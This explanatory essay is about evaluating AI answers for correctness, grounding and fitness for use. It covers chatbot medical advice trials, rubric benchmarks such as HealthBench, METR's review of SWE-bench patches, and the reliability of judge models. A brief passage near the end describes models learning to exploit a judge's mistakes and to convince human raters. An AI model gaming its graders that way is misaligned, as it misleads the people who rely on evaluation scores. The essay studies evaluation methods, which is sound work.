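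Vague answers are common in health advice because "consult a professional" is almost always sound. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend to clinicians, caregivers and patients, found this advice in 63.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers and 97.7% of Grok 4.3's. The audit attributes the difference to each model's house style. Clinicians learn little from this advice because they are already professionals. The vague replies that FACTS Grounding disqualifies are an extreme case of the same problem.

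Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to know what is missing. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old who wanted to give up chloride and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, but not in food. He ate sodium bromide for three months, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026, none repeated the mistake, but Illingworth thinks the problem now is what they leave out. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that six chatbots answering questions about chronic cough were about 80% accurate on average but overlooked significant clinical information in every case.

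Some uses, such as court filings and *systematic reviews*, require evidence even if nobody doubts the answer. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance, and the reviewers have to report where and how they searched. If a model correctly lists every relevant trial but leaves no record of a search, the reviewers have to do the search themselves.

### Grice's maxims and false implications

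The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true sentence can convey something false in "Logic and Conversation", an essay published in 1975. People normally assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, and they interpret each remark in a way that fits this assumption. Grice described cooperative talk with four groups of maxims:

- *Quantity*: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
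- *Quality*: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, since the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. If the passer-by knows that it is closed, the remark is true but gives the driver a false belief. Grice used the term *implicature* for what a remark conveys in this way without stating it.

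Suppose an accident register supports the claim that no train has derailed on the Harrow Bridge since 1960, but the last train crossed in 1959. The claim is correct and grounded, yet readers will wrongly conclude that trains still use the bridge. The claim implicates this but doesn't entail it, since a writer could add "but the last train crossed in 1959" without contradiction. Checks based on entailment miss false implicatures like this one. A one-sided answer can mislead in the same way if readers assume that the side it omits has no good arguments.

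Most of the failures in the table break one of Grice's maxims. Answering a different question breaks the maxim of relation, omitting a condition breaks quantity, and giving a dose the parent can't measure breaks manner. Missing evidence fits less well, because the maxim of quality requires speakers to have evidence, while the court wants to see it. Grice was writing about people, who intend to communicate something. Whether language models have intentions is disputed, but readers draw the same inferences either way.

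### The Oxford trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what people do with a chatbot's medical advice. The University of Oxford study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a bleed on the surface of the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, choosing among self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

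The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK. Each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to trusted websites, most often the National Health Service site. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

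The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
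| Participant chose it at the end | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which means that no more than about 48% of them named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The first three rows show where the information went missing. The models' average success rate fell from about 95% alone to 69% in conversation, partly because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

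The second loss was larger. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants named one at the end. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were relevant. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random, and a correct suggestion is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones.

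In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of the brain bleed. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency between very similar messages. The first person may not have known that the sudden onset mattered, and a doctor would have asked about it.

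The results for the course of action are weaker evidence that correct answers can fail to help users. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so much of their advice was probably wrong. For Llama 3, the difference in accuracy between the model alone and its users was too small to rule out chance.

Two kinds of test without human participants did not predict these results. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on related medical exam questions, but fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

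### Newer models and real patients

These models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, OpenAI reports 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Bean and colleagues expected such gains but thought it unclear whether they would help real users.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots, mostly released between March 2025 and March 2026, judged how soon a person with psychiatric symptoms needed care. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of only 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of their mistakes overestimated urgency. However, they judged the urgency correctly for only about 20% of the people who needed an assessment within a week. Advice that sends nearly everyone to a doctor urgently is safe for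 the patient but is a poor guide to who needs urgent care.

These results don't address the main finding of the Oxford trial, because another model wrote the messages and was instructed to include every fact needed for the decision. The messages had a median length of 564 words, and few frightened people write anything that long and complete. Weilnhammer and colleagues themselves call for tests in which the chatbot has to draw out the facts.

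Kopka, Wang and colleagues studied members of the public in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. The share of correct decisions about where to seek care barely changed with a language model, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom-checking app. The app may have helped because such apps typically take the user through a series of questions, although apps and chatbots differ in other ways too.

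People with training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 participants, students who used a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, so an answer that is useful to them may be unfit for a patient.

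A second objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. They felt no pain or fear, and they earned £2.25 whatever they decided. A real patient might describe the pain better, or panic and describe it worse. But the control group was acting too, so a lack of effort alone does not easily explain why it named more of the right conditions.

There is still little evidence from real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation in a study at one hospital. The study had fixed safety rules in advance for ending a conversation early, and the physicians never needed to use them, but they stepped in with a correction or an addition in up to six conversations. The chatbot asked the questions, which addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial. But the study had no comparison group, was paid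 for by Google's parent company, and doesn't show what patients would decide without a physician present. A registered trial listed by Syfrah is closer to the Oxford design, since it compares members of the public who use DeepSeek with others who use a search engine.

### Grading with a rubric

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers more often ask experts to write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer would contain, with a number of points for each item. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Together, the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

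Each criterion belongs to one of five categories, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Context awareness covers whether the answer suits the user's role and region, and whether the model asks for missing information. Only accuracy corresponds to correctness as defined earlier, and it also includes expressing doubt when the evidence is unclear.

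*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it. Criteria with negative points describe faults. The score for a conversation is

score = (points for all the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points)

The benchmark averages these scores over all conversations, so a conversation with many criteria counts no more than one with few.

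Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin and banged my head yesterday. It still aches. How much ibuprofen can I take?" Warfarin prevents blood clots and makes bleeding more likely. The model answers that ibuprofen relieves many headaches and that adults usually take 200 to 400 mg up to three times a day with food. Both statements are true.

| Criterion | Category | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
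| Tells the user to see a doctor urgently about the head injury | completeness | 10 | no | 0 |
| Explains that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | context | 8 | no | 0 |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | completeness | 5 | no | 0 |
| Uses words that a patient can understand | communication | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Makes no false statement about either drug | accuracy | 3 | yes | 3 |
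| Gives a dose of ibuprofen without mentioning the warfarin | context | −6 | yes | −6 |

The answer earns 1 of 30 possible points, or 3%, although a grader who checked each claim against a pharmacy textbook would give it 100%. If the user had an ordinary headache and took no other medicine, physicians would write a different rubric, and the same answer could score well.

In the same example, the reply "I can't help with that" earns 7 points, or 23%, because it contains no false statement and is easy to understand. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a way to write and refine rubrics automatically, warns that a response that says nothing passes any criterion that only forbids something. It recommends criteria that require the answer to do something, with exceptions for necessary safety rules.

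The other weakness is that points for minor criteria can make up for a serious omission. An answer that met every positive criterion except the first would score 20 out of 30, or 67%, without telling a person with a possible brain bleed to see a doctor.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, address part of this problem in a Chinese test with 2,500 cases. Each case has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer gets no credit until it meets ten of them. If s is the number it meets, its credit is

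max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, one that meets ten scores 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. The threshold stops a model from earning credit for a few scattered points. However, because all the criteria count equally, an answer can omit the most important point and still score well. Zheng and colleagues leave weighting the criteria and penalizing unsafe advice to future work.

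They chose ten because that was about the average for answers written by physicians, who met 34% of the criteria. Doctors also score below models on HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 43.7 for physicians' answers, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The models covered more of what the rubrics required, but a colleague wouldn't necessarily find their answers more useful, because a doctor may give the one fact that matters and leave out what another doctor already knows. The test adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), but this can't restore points for what a doctor left out on purpose. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT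 model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI built the test on which it compared its own models with others.

Rubrics have spread to other professions. *ExecRubrics* (2026) names ProfBench and PRBench as examples with criteria written by experts. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests work with office spreadsheets. To discourage padding, 39 of its tasks have one criterion that requires every correct item and another that forbids any other item. If a manager asks which tenants are behind with the rent, a list of all the tenants in the building would include every right name but fail the second criterion.

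### Code that passes its tests

Spreadsheets and programs can also produce the right result and still be unfit for use. In an invented example from *RubricCraft* (2026), a user asks for a column of totals in a sales workbook. One attempt has a formula in each row, and another has the same numbers pasted in. Both pass a rubric that checks only whether the totals are right. When the user corrects a sales figure the following week, the pasted total won't update and will be wrong.

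METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap for code in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the problem counts as solved if the patch passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

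METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know who or what had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

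After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Only some of the rejected patches were correct but unfit. Maintainers rejected some for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or departures from the project's conventions. Such code may work but makes later changes harder. Other patches were wrong because they did not solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests were too narrow to detect this. As the models improved, more of their failures were due to poor code quality. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainer review about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced working, poorly written solutions to many problems on which the older model had failed the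 tests.

METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models because a human contributor would normally have to supply them. But each model had only one attempt, while people usually revise a patch after comments, so METR does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Newer models may also do better. An earlier and much smaller METR comparison covered 18 harder tasks, for which the original human patches averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. METR's own staff reviewed the code in the earlier comparison, so the later study is better evidence of what maintainers would accept.

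Automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a rejected patch that maintainers found valid.

### Can a test include the user's purpose?

An answer's fitness depends on who is asking, which might suggest that no test can score it. The pub quiz team and the railway historian would give "1932" different marks, and the average would be useless to both.

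The usual reply is to write the purpose into the test. One question can ask for the year the Harrow Bridge opened, for use in a quiz. Another can ask for the date of the first train, with a source that a historian can cite. Each question has its own rubric. ClinConsensus similarly separates 1,004 cases written for patients and their families from 1,496 written for health professionals. METR relied on the maintainers to judge whether code suited its purpose, since they have to maintain it. Such tests produce a score for each use, so a buyer can look at the score for the use they have in mind.

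This works only if the rubric's purpose is also in the question. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists wrong assumptions about audience or legal jurisdiction among the common faults of rubrics. If the question does not mention a country and the rubric requires the American emergency number, a good answer for a British reader loses points. In ordinary use, people often leave out such facts, so the model has to ask or guess. One chatbot in the Oxford trial gave a participant in Britain both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

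A test that supplies every fact removes both this difficulty and the ambiguity. A dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much such choices can matter. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. The test required it to choose one of four levels of urgency and did not let it ask questions. OpenAI replied that people normally use the product differently and can give it more context through follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026).

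In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note that the 52% came from 16 variations on each of only four cases. They ran the original versions of those cases on six other models to test the effect of the format. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time when they had to choose a letter from A to D, but 50% of the time when they read a message written in a patient's style and answered in their own words.

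Every answer behind the second figure told the patient to get care the same day, though the figure sounds worse. The scale had a level for "emergency department now" and another for "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders put "today" in the less urgent one. Most free-text answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care if they had a further sign, and the test ended before the patient could reply. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. An unsuitable answer format can therefore make a test's results misleading about whether the advice would have served the patient, even when the test includes the patient's purpose.

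*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes a separate test of the model's first contact with a patient. Graders would check whether the model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan and leaves notes that a clinician can use. This would measure the skill missing from the headache conversation, where nobody asked how quickly the pain had started. It would not measure what the patient does next. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice on symptoms relies mostly on what they say they intend to do.

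## How far the graders can be trusted

Judge models and other software now produce most scores for correctness and grounding, so their mistakes affect the published figures. Researchers usually test a grader by having people label a sample of answers or claims and comparing those labels with the grader's.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose people label 1,000 claims and find that the sources support 900 of them. Three invented judges then label the same claims.

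| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed, of 900 | 900 | 850 | 820 |
| Unsupported claims flagged, of 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Raw agreement with people | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72% | 86% |

All three agree with people 90% of the time, but Judge A passes everything and is useless for finding unsupported claims. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

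kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge B and people each pass 900 claims. Two raters who each passed 90% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time, both passing 81% of claims and both flagging 1%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa also depends on the sample. A judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones has a kappa of 0.70 if half the claims are unsupported, but only 0.39 if 5% are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. For the same judge, it is 85% in both samples. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. The judge with the higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%) had the lower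 balanced accuracy (75% against 81%) because it missed more of the violations.

### Does a good scorer stay good on other data?

A scorer that matches human judgments on one dataset may not match them on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers that estimate whether a source supports a claim in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* The scorers included a simple count of shared words, measures of similarity in meaning, entailment models, and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

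The main comparison used four datasets, with 1,610 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. A fifth dataset, HAGRID, served as an outside check. The table gives four of the scorers' AUC, a measure here of how well each scorer separates supported claims from unsupported ones. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
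|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight graders on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but little better than chance on LFQA, which has long answers. The graders' rankings on the two datasets were close to opposite, with a Kendall's tau of −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

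The entailment model may have failed on LFQA because the evidence there is long. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, since HAGRID also has long answers but much shorter evidence, and the same model ranked first on it. Another entailment model, trained differently, scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the failure doesn't extend to all entailment models.

Past performance was a poor guide to choosing a scorer. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, it fell short of the best available scorer by 0.17 on average. They conclude that researchers should test a scorer on labelled examples from the data they want to grade. Claude Opus 4.8, which they also tried as a judge, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets and never failed badly, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 72 of 480 claims.

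The audit also shows the risk of using a measure of one property as a measure of another. When the task was to find the passage a sentence had come from, a scorer that compares meanings ranked a right passage first 93% of the time, compared with 59% for an entailment model. On VitaminC, a set of short claims with human labels for support, the same scorer had an AUC of only 0.61, while an entailment model trained for fact-checking reached 0.89. A page that says the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 is very similar in meaning to the claim that it opened in 1932, but it contradicts the claim. A team that reported similarity as grounding would give that citation a high mark. VitaminC is only one dataset, though, and its subject matter differs from that of the passage-finding test, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference in results.

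### What DeepTRACE's correlations leave open

The judge in DeepTRACE, the audit of search and research products, decided about 80,000 times whether a source supported a statement. To check it, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues hired two annotators to make 100 such decisions. The correlation between their labels and the judge's was 0.62, but with a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.7.

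A correlation also does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose 50 of 100 statements are unsupported. Three very different judges would all have a correlation of 0.62 with the true labels:

| | Unsupported statements flagged, of 50 | Supported statements flagged, of 50 | Reported rate of unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 28 | 0 | 28% |
| Balanced judge | 41 | 10 | 51% |
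| Strict judge | 50 | 22 | 72% |

Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5 deep research (12.5% unsupported statements) and Perplexity (97.5%), but they could easily explain the gap between Gemini (54%) and GPT-5's search mode (59%).

Errors can also accumulate, because DeepTRACE counts a statement as unsupported only if the judge finds no support in any listed source. If the judge wrongly finds support in 5% of the sources it reads, and these errors are independent, an unsupported statement in an answer with ten sources has a 40% chance of being counted as supported. Missed support instead raises the measured rate of unsupported statements, and the correlation doesn't show which effect is larger.

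For a second task, the judge rated how confident each answer sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. On 100 answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with people's. DeepTRACE calls an answer overconfident if it is one-sided and gets a 5. If people's ratings ran from 2 to 5 and a judge rated every answer one point lower, the correlation would be 1, but the judge would never give a 5 and so would find no overconfident answers.

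### Judge models on citations

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using answers from 45 systems in a public research competition. People and GPT-4o each labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage as full, partial or no support. They chose the same label 56% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient and found no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for people. If partial support counts as half, the average citation scores 64% by GPT-4o's labels and 53% by people's.

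Even so, the 45 systems ranked in a similar order under both sets of labels, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. A judge that is unreliable on single citations can still rank systems fairly well if it makes similar mistakes across systems.

On another 4,165 pairs, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but some of the rise probably came from people deferring to the label. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a judge is reliable if the human labellers saw its labels first.

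Newer judges do better on some tasks, and expensive ones are not always the best. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight judge models 624 citations from a report with planted errors. One false claim described the Taylor series, a tool in calculus, as a finite sum and cited a textbook page that describes it as infinite. The page is relevant but does not support the claim.

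GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.64 for judging whether the source was relevant, while Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 23 times as much, had 0.55. Kappas for judging whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the F1 scores were too close to distinguish the judges. Judges with similar scores still differed in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones. Six judge models proposed the labels treated as correct, and a human reviewer then checked them, so the labels may be biased towards the judgments of such models.

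Most of this evidence comes from English. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, asked a large Qwen model whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. With a plain instruction, its balanced accuracy was 78% in Spanish and 55% in Amharic (guessing would score 50%). When the model first rated each summary on a fixed list of criteria, and a small program trained on English examples combined the ratings, balanced accuracy rose to 86% in Spanish and 65% in Amharic.

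### Known biases

Researchers have found several kinds of bias in judge models:

- **Position.** A judge that compares two answers may favour the one in a particular place. Researchers can show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe another approach, in which the judge checks each answer's statements separately instead of comparing the answers.
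- **Length.** A judge may reward an answer for being long. Researchers can adjust for length, as Arena does with human votes.
- **Family.** A judge may favour answers from its own model or a related one, which is why FACTS Grounding averages three judges from different companies.
- **Fluency.** A judge may accept a false claim because the text is clear and consistent, which may partly explain why the model raters in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues missed so many of the stronger models' mistakes.

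*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, from 2026, adds self-inconsistency, where a judge may give different verdicts on the same item. Researchers can measure this by running the judge several times, but a judge can also be consistently wrong.

A judge's bias does the most damage when it affects the compared systems unequally. If the judge misses 30% of every system's unsupported claims, all the reported rates are too low, but the ranking may still be correct. If it misses 20% of one system's unsupported claims and 50% of another's because the second writes better, the system with more unsupported claims may rank first.

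Biases matter even more if a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, much as models learned to convince human raters. Test designers often keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which prevents models from memorising the answers. But a model that has learned to exploit a judge will still do well on these questions if the same judge marks them.

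### Are several judges better than one?

Averaging several judges works best if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on entailment questions, each of which 100 people had also answered. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of the people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

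k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the nine judges had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of questions, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. But researchers don't usually know beforehand which judge is best, so a panel can still protect them from choosing a bad one. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so the panel might do better on clearer cases.

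Agreement between judges can give false reassurance. When Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 citations, the two models' kappa with each other was 0.83, but their kappa with people was only about 0.47.

### Correcting a reported rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its results. Suppose 20% of a system's claims are unsupported, and the judge catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Out of 100 claims, it flags 16 of the 20 unsupported ones and 8 of the 80 supported ones, so it reports that 24% are unsupported.

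To recover the true rate, let R be the reported rate, s the share of unsupported claims the judge catches, and f the share of supported claims it wrongly flags. If T is the true rate, then

R = sT + f(1 − T)

and solving for T gives

T = (R − f) / (s − f) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a margin of error.

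This judge overstates the rate of unsupported claims when the true rate is below 33% and understates it when the true rate is higher. The measured rate is 10% when every claim is supported and 45% when half are unsupported. The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are, since true rates of 10% and 30% are measured as 17% and 31%.

The correction makes the most difference for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of peer review, used a model to judge which of 65,704 pairs were similar. On hand-labelled pairs, the model found 87.1% of the similar ones and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. Correcting for these error rates reduces a reported rate of 5% to about 2%. A reported rate below 3.2% would give a negative result, which the study sets to zero.

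Researchers need human labels to estimate s and f, and those estimates add uncertainty. In the 20% example, suppose people label 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues' method then gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, even if the judge grades millions of claims. If people instead labelled 200 of the system's claims at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 5.5 points. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

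The correction is more attractive if researchers can reuse the same estimates of s and f for many systems, but the judge must then have the same error rates on all of them. Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 20% but writes so fluently that the judge catches only 60% of its unsupported claims. The judge reports 20% for this system, which researchers would correct to about 14% using the first system's error rates. The second system would then look better than the first, even though their true rates are equal.

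Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology exam questions. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before using shared rates.

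DeepTRACE's published correlation is not enough for this correction, which needs the two error rates.

### When people disagree

The correction assumes that human labels are correct, but people make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human had disagreed. That person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the first human about a third of the time. Some annotators had missed support in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew. Ispas and colleagues found clear errors in a set of 400 correctness labels, although the annotators had agreed with each other 92% of the time.

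Experts also make many mistakes when grading. *DeepFact* (2026) had researchers with doctorates check claims in AI-written reports on their own specialties, and told them that their pay depended partly on hidden test items. They were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers. The study picked important and risky claims, so the experts might do better on ordinary ones.

Many disagreements are about the standard rather than the facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), a paper on grading AI answers about the news, experts' agreement on whether claims were factual was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. One claim said that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council. Two experts could read the same government statements and disagree about whether they justify "most". Senior experts settled such cases and wrote further guidance, which makes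 the labels more consistent but also more dependent on the senior experts' view.

People can also disagree about what counts as a claim. Suppose an answer calls the Harrow Bridge "a fine example of 1930s engineering" and says that it opened in 1932, and the source gives only the year. A grader who treats the praise as opinion will count one claim and score the answer 100%. A grader who thinks the praise needs a source will count two and score it 50%, even though both agree on what the source contains.

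Such choices can affect which grader looks best. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the ranking of fact-checking models.

The choice of human raters can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge model with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores for how consistent each summary was with its article had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and 0.03 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.63 with the average of the other crowdworkers' ratings, so they were not answering at random, but their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts had also seen each other's first ratings before giving their final ones, and the cause of the split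 is unknown. A researcher who calibrated a judge on the crowdworkers' labels would be estimating something quite different from one who used the experts' labels.
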